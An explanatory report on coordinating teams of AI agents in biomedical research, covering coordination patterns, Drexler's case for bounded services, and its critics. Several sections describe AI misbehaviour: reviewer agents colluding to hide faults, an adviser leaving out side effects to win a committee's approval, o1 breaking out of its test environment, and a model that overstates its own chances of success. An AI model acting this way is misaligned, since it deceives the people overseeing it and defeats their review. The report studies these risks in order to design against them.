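# Coordinating AI Systems That Take Different Roles in Biomedical Research

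## Research roles and the ways to coordinate them

Biomedical research ranges from reading thousands of papers to keeping cells alive in an incubator. Since 2024, research groups and companies have built teams of AI systems that divide this work. For example, one system proposes hypotheses, another plans experiments, and another looks for mistakes. Eric Drexler had proposed this kind of division in 2019 as an alternative to giving a single general system a goal like "cure cancer". A person or program has to coordinate the systems, deciding which one does each task and which results each one sees, so that their work forms one sound project.

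Engineers use the basic terms loosely, so this report defines them. An *agent* is an AI system, today usually a language model with tools, that chooses its own steps towards an assigned task. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, which direct their own process, from workflows, whose steps programmers write in advance. An *AI service* does one bounded task on request and has no wider goal. An example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a protein. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, classifies it as specialised scientific AI, separate from assistants, agents and the hybrid systems that also run physical experiments, though he grants that the categories overlap. A *tool* is anything an agent uses to carry out its task, such as a search engine or a robot arm. A service such as AlphaFold becomes a tool when an agent, rather than a biologist, sends it a sequence.

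### A project from question to trial

Suppose a university group wants a drug target for pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs. The steps in this hypothetical project are the usual ones. A target is what a drug acts on, often a gene or a protein. There is no set way to find one beyond an educated guess, according to *Understand The R&D Process* from NCATS, the US government's centre for turning laboratory findings into treatments. The target must also respond measurably to a therapy, both in cells and in a living organism.

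A literature agent first collects earlier findings on lung scarring and sorts them by whether they came from mice or patients and whether anyone has replicated them. A hypothesis agent then uses these findings to propose claims that an experiment could disprove. For example, it might propose that a protein, P, keeps scar-forming cells active, so blocking P would slow the disease. A modelling agent then computes what else should be true if the claim is right, such as whether diseased lungs contain more P than healthy ones and which other organs a drug that blocks P would harm.

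A design agent plans the experiment, including what to compare, how many samples to use, and which result would count against the hypothesis. If the plan involves patients' tissue or animals, an ethics committee has to approve it. Technicians or robots then carry out the experiment in a *wet lab*, a laboratory that handles physical samples. An analysis agent cleans the data and runs the statistics. A *reviewer agent*, which looks for faults in other agents' work, checks whether the analysis left out inconvenient samples and whether the experiment tested the hypothesis at all. A *hand-off* occurs each time a result or an instruction passes from one role to the next.

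Somebody also has to allocate money and instrument time, since a group may have three promising proteins but only one suitable microscope. This role is easy to forget. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) divides a biomedical project into nine main tasks, from reading the literature to publication, but doesn't include budget allocation among them.

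Only one of the nine tasks on their list, running the experiment, is physical. They think future AI could speed up the desk work as much as 100-fold and the physical work 25-fold, though the eight senior researchers they questioned doubted that designing and running experiments would become much faster. Their practical example is pulmonary fibrosis, where one company reported going from discovery to a candidate for preclinical testing in 18 months, compared with at least five or six years by the usual route. But the physical step limits these gains. If lab work takes 12 months of an 18-month project, agents that did everything else instantly would save only six months. Good coordination can therefore help such a project mainly by improving the choice of experiments and reducing the number of pointless ones.

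A research project runs as a *closed loop* when the results of one experiment determine the next. This is easier in mathematics, where a computer can often check a proposed solution immediately and at almost no cost. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that each test in biomedicine is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. It proposes that scientists choose the experiments while AI keeps a record that links each result to the hypothesis being tested. A record that also names the data, software, agent and responsible person is a *provenance record*.

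If P is still a candidate after all this, the group looks for a drug that acts on it. Robots may screen large libraries of compounds, and the best few go on to further tests. NCATS describes this stage as the one with the greatest potential for failure, and researchers often have to go back and choose another target. The FDA's *The Drug Development Process* lays out the stages that follow in the United States: laboratory and animal tests of safety, trials in people, the regulator's review, and monitoring once the drug is on sale. A mistake that the literature agent made in the first week could, in principle, go unnoticed until a clinical trial years later.

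### One model in many roles, or separate systems

The software usually fills these roles by running one language model repeatedly with different instructions. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), for example, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for all nine of its agents, three of which were analysts that proposed computational experiments and six of which ran them.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) makes the point exact. It writes an agent as a triple (*b*, *p*, *τ*), where *b* is the underlying model, *p* the instructions that define its role and *τ* its tools. A team is homogeneous if every member has the same *b*, and most current teams are. One model could then play all the parts in turn within a single long conversation. Under three conditions this produces transcripts with the same probabilities as the team would:

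- the tools always return the same output for the same input;
- the choice of who goes next depends only on the visible history and the tools' outputs;
- the model picks its words by a deterministic rule, or both set-ups share the same random draws.

The proof is short because both set-ups send the same question to the same model at every step. In tests on seven benchmarks, covering tasks such as coding, mathematics and travel planning, the single agent did about as well as the team and cost less because it did not have to reprocess the shared background for each role. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and none of the benchmarks was a research project.

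The argument assumes that every role reads the whole history. In the fibrosis project, the group could show the reviewer agent the raw data and the conclusion but hide the analysis agent's reasoning. The team would then no longer be equivalent to one long conversation, even though it runs on one model. So separate roles can still make a difference when they separate information or permissions, while a new job title in the instructions does much less. But this kind of separation can't give the reviewer different knowledge. If the model has absorbed a false belief about P, the agent that proposes P and the agent that reviews the proposal probably both hold it. Mistakes that several systems tend to make on the same cases are *correlated errors*, and they are the main reason to want a reviewer built on a different model.

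Other systems are built separately. For example, the university's agents might plan the work while a company sells predictions from its own model of lung tissue and a contract laboratory runs the robots under its own scheduling software. The university can't read the contractor's instructions or reset its agents, and each party has its own costs and interests. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) expect owners to guard their models against copying, and they treat it as normal for agents competing for the same work to differ in running costs and access to documents.

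Which model an agent runs on is separate from who runs the agent. A university can get some independence of judgement without an outside partner by running its reviewer agent on a different developer's model from the one its other agents use. Two legally separate organisations with no connection to each other may rent the same model, and their agents will then quite possibly overlook the same problems.

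### Five ways to coordinate

The simplest arrangement is a *fixed sequence*. A programmer decides the order once, from literature through to review, and each agent sees little beyond what the previous one passed on. In 2024 most automated research systems worked like this, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026). Later steps can build on earlier mistakes, as when the literature agent reports a mouse finding as a human one. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which classifies systems built for finance, describes such pipelines as fast but lacking error correction. Anthropic suggests automatic checks between steps. The fibrosis group, for example, might use one to block any hypothesis that cites no data from patients. A fixed order also poorly suits a search that often has to go back to the start, because the programmer must plan for every return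 in advance.

A *coordinator* is an agent or program that divides the work, assigns it and combines the results. In the fibrosis project, it might send one agent to read about P, another to check P's role in the heart, and a third to draft an experiment, then change the plan as results come in. It sees a summary of everything, while the other agents see only their own assignments. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with this arrangement for most purposes, but describes the coordinator as an information bottleneck. If the second agent finds that heart muscle depends on P, the third will learn this only if the coordinator sees that it matters for the experiment and passes it on intact. Such details often get lost in summaries after several hand-offs. All work also stops if the coordinator fails.

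In a *group discussion*, all the agents read one another's arguments and reply over several rounds. They decide by vote or agreement, or the agent that writes up the result decides. The research group could use this method to choose which of its three proteins to examine under the microscope. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* reports better accuracy over two to four rounds of structured debate, but also a risk that the agents persuade one another of the same wrong answer. That risk seems greater when all the agents use the same model, since they start from similar beliefs. Gao and colleagues use discussion more narrowly. Their agents criticise proposals before anyone spends computing time on them, and the teams can continue to pursue different ideas.

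A *shared record* is a store of findings and plans that all agents can read and some can change. Each agent uses it to decide what to do next, so agents need to send each other few direct messages. (Programmers call it a blackboard, and the idea is decades old, dating back to systems such as Hearsay-II.) If the analysis agent records that blocking P also damaged healthy cells, the design agent can drop two planned experiments without waiting for an order. Gao and colleagues have their agents keep a register of dead ends so that none of them repeats a failure. Anthropic warns that two agents may chase the same lead, or answer each other's entries indefinitely, unless somebody has set a rule for stopping. A wrong entry also reaches every reader at once. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) observes that recent blackboard systems built on language models still rely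 on a controlling agent to choose who acts or which request to post, so their agents are not fully independent.

The last method is *bidding for tasks*. In the version that Gemp and colleagues tested, agents bid for the right to do the next step. The winner buys the work as it stands, improves it, and sells it to the winner of the next auction. If the wet lab's agent pays 5 credits for an experimental design, spends 30 on running it and sells the data for 40, it keeps 5. A bidder needs to know its own costs and the current state of the project, but not anyone's overall plan. This would suit a project in which a university, a company and a contractor each run their own agents, since none of them has to take orders from the others. But the method needs competing bidders. If only one laboratory can do the imaging, it can offer almost nothing for the design, and the design agent can't cover its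 costs. Gemp and colleagues saw a market fail in this way in an artificial test case. Language models are also poor judges of their own costs and chances of success, so the researchers trained a small separate network to place each agent's bids.

Real projects mix these methods. The fibrosis group might use a coordinator for the overall plan and a shared record for the reading. Any of the methods can include an *approval point*, where work stops until a named person agrees to continue. *The self-driving lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a proposed automated laboratory with three specialised agents and a coordinator. The laboratory's designers want people to check every transition in the cycle and oversee how the laboratory spends its resources.

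### What the evidence has to answer

Developers often use several agents where one would do better, according to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*. When several agents do outperform one, it may be because they use more computation. Anthropic attributes the success of such systems mainly to their using enough tokens, the units of text a model processes. A fair comparison would have to let the single agent use as many tokens as the group.

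Anthropic warns that a reviewer agent with no criteria beyond "is this good?" will tend to approve whatever it receives. A reviewer that uses the same model as the author may approve the author's mistakes even when its criteria are strict. A team's ability to catch its own errors is therefore better measured by how many real faults its reviewers find and how much sound work they reject than by how many reviewers it has.

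When several people and AI agents contribute to a decision, it can be hard to determine who is responsible for the outcome. Suppose a drug against P harms volunteers in a trial, and investigators trace the decision to test it back to a misread mouse study. The university chose the agents, a developer trained the model, a contractor ran the experiment, and someone signed off at the approval point, perhaps after reading a one-page summary written by another agent.

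## The argument for many specialised services instead of one agent

Drexler argues for dividing up biomedical research in response to a thought experiment by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a draft of his paper "The Value Learning Problem", Soares imagined telling a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, to cure cancer without harming the patient. That instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources, building robotic laboratories that harm nature, or kidnapping people to experiment on. The system could do these things without malice, because more money, laboratories and test subjects would all bring a cure closer, and the instruction protects only the patient.

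Forbidding kidnapping would close only one of the gaps. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, because these help achieve almost any goal. He called this *instrumental convergence*.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discusses the cancer example in Section 28. Drexler accepts that nobody could safely give a goal as broad as curing cancer to a self-improving general agent. He argues that nobody needs to, because a large collection of AI services could do the same research without any one of them having that goal.

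### From one goal to many roles

Drexler begins by listing who does what in biomedicine:

| Area | Roles |
|---|---|
| Scientific research | Developing techniques; carrying out experiments; modelling biological systems |
| Research direction | Allocating resources; managing projects; competitors and reviewers |
| Clinical practice | Patients; physicians; health service providers |
| Oversight | Citizens' groups; regulatory agencies; legislatures |

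The lower two rows consist of people and institutions. A patient can refuse a treatment and a regulator can stop a trial, so medicine already has many points where someone can say no. Drexler also includes resource allocation, which Hebenstreit and colleagues left off their list of nine tasks. He puts competitors and reviewers in the same row, which makes rivalry part of how research is run.

Drexler then claims that diverse AI systems could automate and coordinate the research tasks. Even a single diagnostic test takes several kinds of expertise, and a manager choosing between proposals has to weigh their harms and benefits to people as well as their technical merits. Developers would automate such tasks one at a time. Drexler finds it hard to imagine them treating all of cancer research as one task for one generic system to learn.

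Drexler gives his reasons in Section 38, on how broadly capable systems coordinate narrower ones. A company can do things no individual could because its members know different things. Its chemists and accountants can train at the same time, since neither group needs much of what the other is learning. Drexler expected machine learning to benefit from the same separation. If developers put all these skills into one system, the divisions would still exist inside it but would be harder to see. He cites a Google translation system in which one component passes pieces of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. These networks specialised during training without anyone assigning them subjects. This is good evidence for specialisation but weaker evidence for separate systems, because the small networks were all parts of one model.

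A service's safety comes from the limits on its task, which in Rohin Shah's review of Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* include limits on resources and time. For example, a translation system's task ends once it has translated the sentence. Acquiring more computers or preventing its own shutdown would waste effort, and training for efficiency tends to remove such waste. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents Drexler's proposal as a network of services, in which each service makes decisions towards its own short-term goal and can use another's output as input. The network can be very competent even though each service has limited resources.

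Each task has to be limited in time and methods as well as subject matter. "Find a drug for pulmonary fibrosis" is limited to one disease, but not to any budget or number of years. A service asked to "rank these three proteins by Friday, using these data" would have little use for stolen resources. Most roles in the fibrosis project could be limited this way, though the coordinator's would be difficult to limit.

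### Oversight as part of the task

Drexler names three areas of biomedical research that need strong human oversight: investment of resources, experiments on living organisms, and clinical applications. Laws, regulations and institutional rules typically already require oversight in these areas. He therefore treats it as part of the task, so a system that developed a drug without the required approvals would have failed at biomedical research even if the drug worked.

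Most of Soares's disasters would occur in these same areas. Theft and runaway laboratory building misuse resources, and kidnapping test subjects is a crime committed in experimentation. If people really control money and access to living subjects, a service that designs a bad plan can't carry it out.

But the overseers would have far too much to read, so Drexler proposes AI tools to help them. One service would describe the likely consequences of research proposals for people. Another would predict which parts people would object to, so that a committee could spend its time on those. Section 22 explains how developers might build this *model of human approval*. News, fiction, court records and sitcoms show how people react to what others do. A system could learn from these reactions, and volunteers could then try to fool it with difficult cases.

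Suppose the fibrosis group plans a trial of a drug that blocks P, with a consent form that plays down the risks. An approval model might well flag the form, since people have written a lot about deceiving patients. But it couldn't flag that blocking P damages the heart if nobody had predicted that. Drexler himself distinguishes predicting whether people would approve of an outcome from predicting the outcome.

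The service that forecasts consequences is harder to build. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked in the discussion under Shah's review how anyone could train a system to foresee the disruption from a new technology with so few past examples. A general-purpose reasoner might manage it, but it could also replace many of the narrow services. Shah said he didn't have a detailed account of how to build the forecasting service.

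An adviser might also mislead the people who approve its plans. In Section 25 Drexler suggests a way to remove the incentive. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a committee accepts plan *x*, *V*(*x*) the value of the result if it does, and *V*₀ the value if it refuses. The expected result of giving the advice is then

*p*(*x*)*V*(*x*) + (1 − *p*(*x*))*V*₀.

An adviser that maximises this whole expression can gain by raising *p*, for example by leaving out a side effect. If it maximises only *V*(*x*), the value of the result given acceptance, it gains nothing from persuasion. The reasoning is sound, but developers have to measure *V* independently of the committee's opinion, because training the adviser on how highly committees rate its plans would reward persuasion again.

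### Tasks without a formal definition

Soares's example depends on the difficulty of writing down a complete and safe goal. Drexler replies that developers often don't write one down. Google's developers trained its translation system on tens of millions of sentence pairs without giving it a formal definition of translation. The task was implicit in those examples, the scoring method and the limits on computing resources. Drexler thinks this might hold for many biomedical tasks too, though he calls the range of tasks that fit the pattern an open question.

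Biomedical roles differ in how many solved cases there are to learn from. Predicting a protein's shape, like translation, has many. Choosing which protein deserves four years of funding has fewer, and the outcome may take a decade to appear. In his *Book Review* on the blog Slate Star Codex (2019), Scott Alexander raised the same problem with the example of planning a defence against nuclear attack. People handle unfamiliar problems with common sense gained from thousands of other subjects. Drexler's answer was that a service can also have broad knowledge without becoming an agent with its own goals. Alexander wasn't sure whether Drexler was right.

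Language models have since made this part of the argument more plausible. They cover most subjects to some extent, and people can give them tasks in ordinary words. But when developers define a task by example, any faults in the examples become part of the task. An analysis agent trained on published papers, which report successes more often than failures, may learn to treat finding an effect as a sign of good research.

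### Rival services and the problem of collusion

Engineers building something complex often ask for competing proposals, send them to independent reviewers and appoint a team to attack the design. In Section 12, on why general agents offer no compelling value, Drexler argues that these practices would still work even if all the participants were superintelligent, as long as they were independent. People who expected general agents had argued that several of them would end up with such similar knowledge and objectives that they would in effect be one. Drexler counts it as an advantage of services that developers can make them different from one another.

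The services might instead cooperate to deceive their users. If the hypothesis agent exaggerated the case for P and the reviewer agent deliberately let it pass, the review would be worthless. Drexler argues in Section 20 that such collusion is fragile, and he sets out the conditions that help or hinder it:

| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants |
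| It can succeed even if some refuse to join | It fails unless everyone joins |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories or opposed objectives |
| Repeated decisions that all can observe | Single decisions, mostly unobserved |
| Everyone knows these circumstances | Participants know little about the circumstances |

He thinks good design favours the right-hand column anyway. A developer who wants reliable answers will ask several different systems, add several critics, start each one afresh for each problem and give it only the relevant information. A critic with no memory of earlier problems can't return a favour from one of them. Since any one critic might expose a deception, adding more systems can make the result safer even if nobody trusts any individual system.

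Drexler also considers a worst case in which each system is clever enough to infer that others like it exist and decides to cooperate with them. He answers that such a system would also infer that it faces critics unlike itself, and would see that deception was too risky.

The argument depends on conditions that some current teams of research agents don't meet. Gao and colleagues' nine agents are few and similar, since they all use one model, and a shared register lets them see what the others have done. This doesn't show that the agents would collude, but the team lacks much of the protection Drexler describes. To get it, a group would have to hide information from its critic agents, clear their memories and use different models. It would then lose a benefit of shared memory, which helps collusion but also stops agents from repeating one another's failures.

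Correlated errors can also make a review fail without collusion, because the reviewer shares the hypothesis agent's mistake. Diversity among the agents helps here too, but the risk of exposure doesn't, because neither agent is concealing anything.

### Whether the coordinator becomes the agent

Something still has to decide what each specialised service does next, and that coordinator could become the single agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. Dai asked what would happen if somebody requested a plan to cure cancer from a planning service. The service would count as bounded if it ran for an hour on a fixed amount of computing power and then stopped, but its plan could still involve deceiving anyone who might interfere, or even human extinction. A person who read the plan could reject it, but somebody in a hurry might connect the planner directly to services that carry out plans.

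*Tools want to become agents* adds a reason why a planner might itself recommend this. The best plan uses its owner's resources as effectively as possible, and those resources include the AI doing the planning. For the fibrosis group, the fastest plan on paper might well be to let the coordinator run the project.

Shah replied to Dai that the dangerous steps would be in the plan, where people could inspect them, and that users could ask for a plan that follows the ordinary meaning of their request. He thought this made the problem easier but had trouble explaining why. He also agreed with Dai that the question was crucial and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to settle it for everyone.

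Peter McCluskey, another participant, first replied that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal for any software and would have people break it down. After rereading the report, he concluded that senior decision makers would have access to planners that could pursue dangerously broad goals, and would probably restrict who else could use them. This assumes that fairly responsible organisations develop such services well before anyone else has something equally powerful. McCluskey found this assumption plausible but thought it one of the weakest parts of the analysis.

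In Section 13, Drexler describes a service that coordinates the others and gives users a single point of contact. This coordinator could look like an agent, since people had imagined a well-behaved general agent doing much the same job. Drexler also says that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents.

So the limits on the coordinator's powers matter more than the division of work, which doesn't answer Soares by itself. In the fibrosis project, the coordinator can propose an animal study, but it needs a person's agreement to fund or start one. If the group gives it the budget and lets it order experiments freely, they will have rebuilt much of the agent in Soares's example, even if twenty specialists work under it.

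### Whether one integrated agent would work better

Services could be safer than agents and still lose to them in the market. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that services will lose. His argument is about *tool AI*, which only supplies information and leaves every action to people. One example is a system that predicts which chemicals will make useful drugs, while doctors decide which ones to test and then run the trials.

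His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which gives the gain from speeding up part of a process. If people take a share *h* of the total time and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times faster. However large *s* becomes, the result can't exceed 1/*h*. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, as in Gwern's example, the system can never run more than twice as fast as it does now.

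The incentive to drop human approvals grows as the rest of a project gets faster. If approvals take four weeks of an 18-month fibrosis project (about 78 weeks), removing them would save only about 5 per cent of the time. But suppose AI and robots make the other 74 weeks of work 25 times faster, which Hebenstreit and colleagues thought possible for physical tasks. That work would then take about three weeks, and approvals would take up more than half of a seven-week project.

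Drexler answers in Section 27 that important strategic choices rarely have to be fast. A system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options, and a person can choose between options quickly. In medicine, a company also can't simply sell its drug sooner by skipping a required approval. Gwern accepts that regulation may slow or stop the move to agents in some fields, but he expects the pressure to continue.

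Gwern's other argument is that acting makes a system better at learning. A trial that checks its results as they arrive can often stop with a fraction of the usual sample. Researchers who choose each measurement based on the previous ones can sometimes be at least 50 per cent more efficient than those who divide their measurements equally. A design agent that orders the next experiment should therefore learn more than a program that only scores a fixed list. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it should be at least as good as a tool once it has learned when acting doesn't help.

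These points are stronger objections to tool AI than to Drexler's proposal, which allows agents with limited tasks. For example, an agent could choose the next 20 experiments within a fixed budget and then stop. This would provide much of the benefit Gwern describes without giving the agent an open-ended goal. People still disagree about how much more the agent could learn if it were also free to raise money, hire laboratories and change the research question.

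Shah's more technical objection was that in computer vision and language processing, a single system that learned the whole task had outperformed systems that engineers assembled from separate parts. He therefore expected services to arrive first and integrated systems to overtake them once developers had enough data and computing power. Drexler replied by email that integrated agents only seem simpler because their mechanism is hidden. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since a complicated mechanism may still perform better.

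The exchange separated the question of whether future systems will be modular or opaque from the question of whether an opaque system would pursue long-term goals. Shah continued to disagree with Drexler on the first. On the second, he thought it reasonable to expect even integrated systems to specialise in bounded tasks, but he still worried that training might produce a hidden search for goals inside them.

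Developers could also take a middle course by training separate services together, so that a mistake by the analysis agent leads to changes in the literature agent. Shah expected that the information these services exchange would gradually become harder for people to interpret. This would weaken one of the main safety advantages of dividing the work, which is that people can check what one agent passes to another.

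### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

In Section 14, Drexler discusses the risks of his own proposal. Powerful services could help somebody build the dangerous agent he wants to avoid. Criminals could use these services, and companies could use them to make products that harm the people who enjoy them. A biomedical service that helps one group develop a treatment might help another do harm. Drexler also warns that connected services could begin to behave like an agent that nobody designed.

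One reply is that a group of agents doesn't usually have a single goal, even if each member does. Suppose three agents vote on which of the proteins P, Q and R to study:

- The literature agent prefers P, then Q, then R.
- The modelling agent prefers Q, then R, then P.
- The design agent prefers R, then P, then Q.

In a group of three, two members prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P. The group's choices form a cycle, so no single ranking explains them. Shah argues more generally that a system of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent.

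But a group can do damage without having a goal. Gwern's example is navigation apps, which can make traffic worse in a neighbourhood by sending each driver along the route that looks quickest. Something similar could happen in research. A literature agent might favour striking findings, a design agent might favour small, cheap experiments, and a budget agent might fund whatever last gave a positive result. Each rule has some merit, but together they would send money towards results that arose by chance, and a test of any one agent might not reveal the problem.

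Drexler expects developers to learn which arrangements cause trouble and avoid them. He argues that a system made of stable parts is easier to test than a single agent that keeps modifying itself. That seems right, but stable parts make a system easier to control without making it safe. He calls for more research on when connected services start to act like agents.

### After language models

In 2019, Alexander illustrated the proposal with Google Translate and the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which were different AIs that there seemed to be no reason to combine. Today a single language model can translate a paper, write the code to analyse its data and suggest the next experiment. Drexler found it hard to imagine one generic system learning the whole range of biomedical research, but this has turned out to be a poor guide to what one system can do, at least for desk work.

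Drexler returned to his argument in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems, but one general technology had instead provided many services. He thought general ability made specialisation easier, since developers can adapt the same model to a particular role with instructions and some extra training. But he conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that somebody would probably build them. He also worried that a model that could play many characters could play a dangerous one. He still believed that a group of task-focused agents would be safer and easier to develop than an equally capable single agent.

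This changes how far a role limits what an agent can do. A program with knowledge only of protein shapes can't plan a kidnapping. A reviewer agent that runs on a general model could, in principle, attempt any other job in the project, because its role limits only the information, tools and permissions it receives. Drexler already argued in Section 21 of the original report that a system with broad knowledge can have a narrow task, so his case still holds for general models. But it now depends more on training and access controls, and less on limiting what knowledge a system has.

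*Keep the Future Human* (2023), a later argument for building tools instead of superhuman general agents, reflects the same change. Its definition of tool AI combines general-purpose models with narrow ones and adds guaranteed control, which is the difficult part. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Soares's book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that engineers cannot produce obedient tools just by wishing for them, and that training AI systems to be more effective also tends to make them more driven. One example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test.

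### Predictions that evidence could test

Drexler expects that training a system more strongly for a bounded task will make it less likely to do anything else, whereas Soares and Yudkowsky expect systems to take more unrequested initiative as they become better at difficult tasks. Researchers could test this by giving successive models the same research role and counting how often each one exceeds its permissions. More frequent violations by more capable models would be serious evidence against Drexler, particularly if developers had trained those models to stay within the role.

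If his argument about specialisation is right, a divided team will do at least as well as one general agent with the same tools and computing budget. The advantage should be greatest in long projects whose parts are largely independent. If the single agent keeps doing better, as Shah expected it eventually would, then anyone who divides the work for safety will have to accept worse performance.

If Drexler is right about independent checks, reviewers with different training and information should find more faults than copies of the system that produced the work. Agents should also conceal one another's faults less often when they share no memory and can't observe one another's earlier decisions. Collusion that persisted under those conditions would directly contradict Section 20.

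Gwern predicts that human control will erode, and he saw signs of this in the American drone programme, where operational pressure seemed to be pushing human overseers towards approving decisions without properly reviewing them. A research group could check for the same change by occasionally inserting a plan with a known flaw and recording whether the person approving plans stops it. Drexler's proposal depends on that person continuing to catch flawed plans even as the agents submit more of them.

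## What coordination theory predicts about checking and budgets

In 1980, computer scientists published two designs for dividing a problem among several programs, one based on bidding and the other on a shared record. Teams of language-model agents now use versions of both. The original papers describe the conditions each design needs, and a research group can check whether its own team meets them. The group can then use simple arithmetic to work out how much a reviewer adds to a chain of steps and when an experiment is worth its price.

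### Bidding in the Contract Net

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described a network of computers that share out work by contract. No computer is permanently in charge. A computer with a task to give away acts as its manager, and the one that takes the task is the contractor. A contractor can also split its task and become the manager of the pieces. Smith's example was a network of sensors that together map the vehicle traffic in an area. Each task goes through four steps:

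1. The manager announces the task, with a short description, the conditions for bidding, the information a bid must contain and a deadline.
2. Idle computers that meet the conditions compare the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best.
3. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract, before the deadline if a good enough bid arrives.
4. The contractor reports its results, either in stages or all at once.

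In the fibrosis project, the design agent might announce an imaging task open only to laboratories with a certain microscope and permission to handle human tissue. Each bidder would state its equipment and its earliest available date.

The method needs a common language for describing tasks. Smith supplied the form of the messages but left their content to the user, which he admitted was the difficult part. The tasks also have to be fairly independent and large enough to justify the messages. Literature searches fit this description well, but data analysis fits it less well because the analyst often has to ask whoever ran the experiment what happened to a sample.

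A manager that receives no bids also needs the reason. The other computers may be busy, be ineligible or have ranked another task higher, so Smith added a separate reply for each case. The manager can wait and announce the task again if they are busy, but it may have to relax the conditions if they are all ineligible. A manager can also detect when a contractor breaks down and offer the task to others.

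The bids in the traffic example gave a sensor's position and equipment but no prices, and the manager accepted them as true. Smith could assume honesty because all the computers were cooperating on one problem. That assumption may not hold for a contract laboratory, which has other customers and its own accounts.

### The Hearsay-II blackboard

*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes a program from Carnegie Mellon University that had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. Separate modules dealt with sounds, syllables, words and grammar, and they communicated only through a shared record called the blackboard. Each module ran when a certain kind of entry appeared there. For example, a new guess about a syllable started the module that looked up words containing it. Every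 guess had a credibility rating, which the system revised as other guesses supported or contradicted it.

The modules could produce far more guesses than the computer had time to follow up, so a scheduler estimated how useful each waiting step would be and ran the most promising one first. In one experiment, the scheduler reduced the share of words the system got wrong from 48 to 29 per cent and more than halved the computing time. The modules were the same with and without the scheduler, so the improvement came from better coordination.

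Erman and colleagues list three requirements for such a system. Some sequence of steps must lead to the right answer, the ratings must place that answer above the alternatives, and the search must stay within a limit on time or computing power. The fibrosis group could fail the first requirement if the disease depends on a cell type that none of its agents has data on. The second is harder to meet in biology than in speech recognition. Hearsay-II could compare each guess with a recording of the sentence, but an agent that rates a hypothesis by its fit with published papers will rate it wrongly when those papers are wrong.

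The modules did most of their intermediate work in private, and the developers' attempts to move it onto the blackboard either failed or made the system intolerably slow. A research team that uses a shared record will probably also have to leave a lot out of it, so a reviewer that needs the intermediate steps will have to get them from a separate log.

Another Carnegie Mellon program, HARPY, beat Hearsay-II on the same tests, misunderstanding 5 per cent of sentences to Hearsay-II's 9 per cent. HARPY's developers had combined all its knowledge into one large network. Erman and colleagues attributed its success partly to more tuning and a broader search. But they accepted that once people know a good method for a task, a program built around that method will usually do better than one that keeps deciding what to do next. They expected HARPY's design to struggle with problems that need more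 complex kinds of knowledge. Shah's objection to Drexler, that integrated systems tend to overtake modular ones, therefore has a precedent more than forty years old.

### Why bidders exaggerate

Suppose the university can do an imaging job itself for 30 and be certain of success, or pay a contractor 10 and risk failure. Success is worth 100. The university nets 70 by doing the job itself, and an average of 100*q* − 10 by hiring a contractor that succeeds with probability *q*. It should therefore hire the contractor only if *q* is above 80 per cent, which gives a contractor that expects to succeed 60 per cent of the time a reason to claim 90.

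Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, analyse a similar situation, in which a user repeatedly decides whether to give a task to an AI agent that reports its own chances of success. The agent receives its fee even if it fails, so only concern for its reputation discourages it from exaggerating. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-round version of this game. If the user trusted every report, she would blame failures on bad luck, so an agent could exaggerate without arousing suspicion. An agent may also sometimes understate its chances. The user sees results only for tasks she hands over, so an agent that expects to fail can protect its record by persuading her not to give it the task.

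The researchers then had a language model play the agent and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculated that its reporting would eliminate 68 per cent of the gains from delegation. A more sceptical user couldn't have recovered most of this loss, because the reports no longer contained the necessary information. Their setup has no rival bidders, but competition would probably increase the incentive to overstate confidence, since an agent that reported low confidence could lose the job to one that reported more.

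Bidders can also overstate their ability without meaning to. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. The contracts were chosen so that a model had an even chance of being able to complete each one. GPT 4.1's forecasts hardly changed as it received its results, and Sonnet 3.5 became only somewhat less overconfident. Both models are old, but an auction can make even a small error of this kind worse. If three laboratories each have a 70 per cent chance of success and honestly estimate it at 60, 70 and 80 per cent, the manager will choose the one that overestimated.

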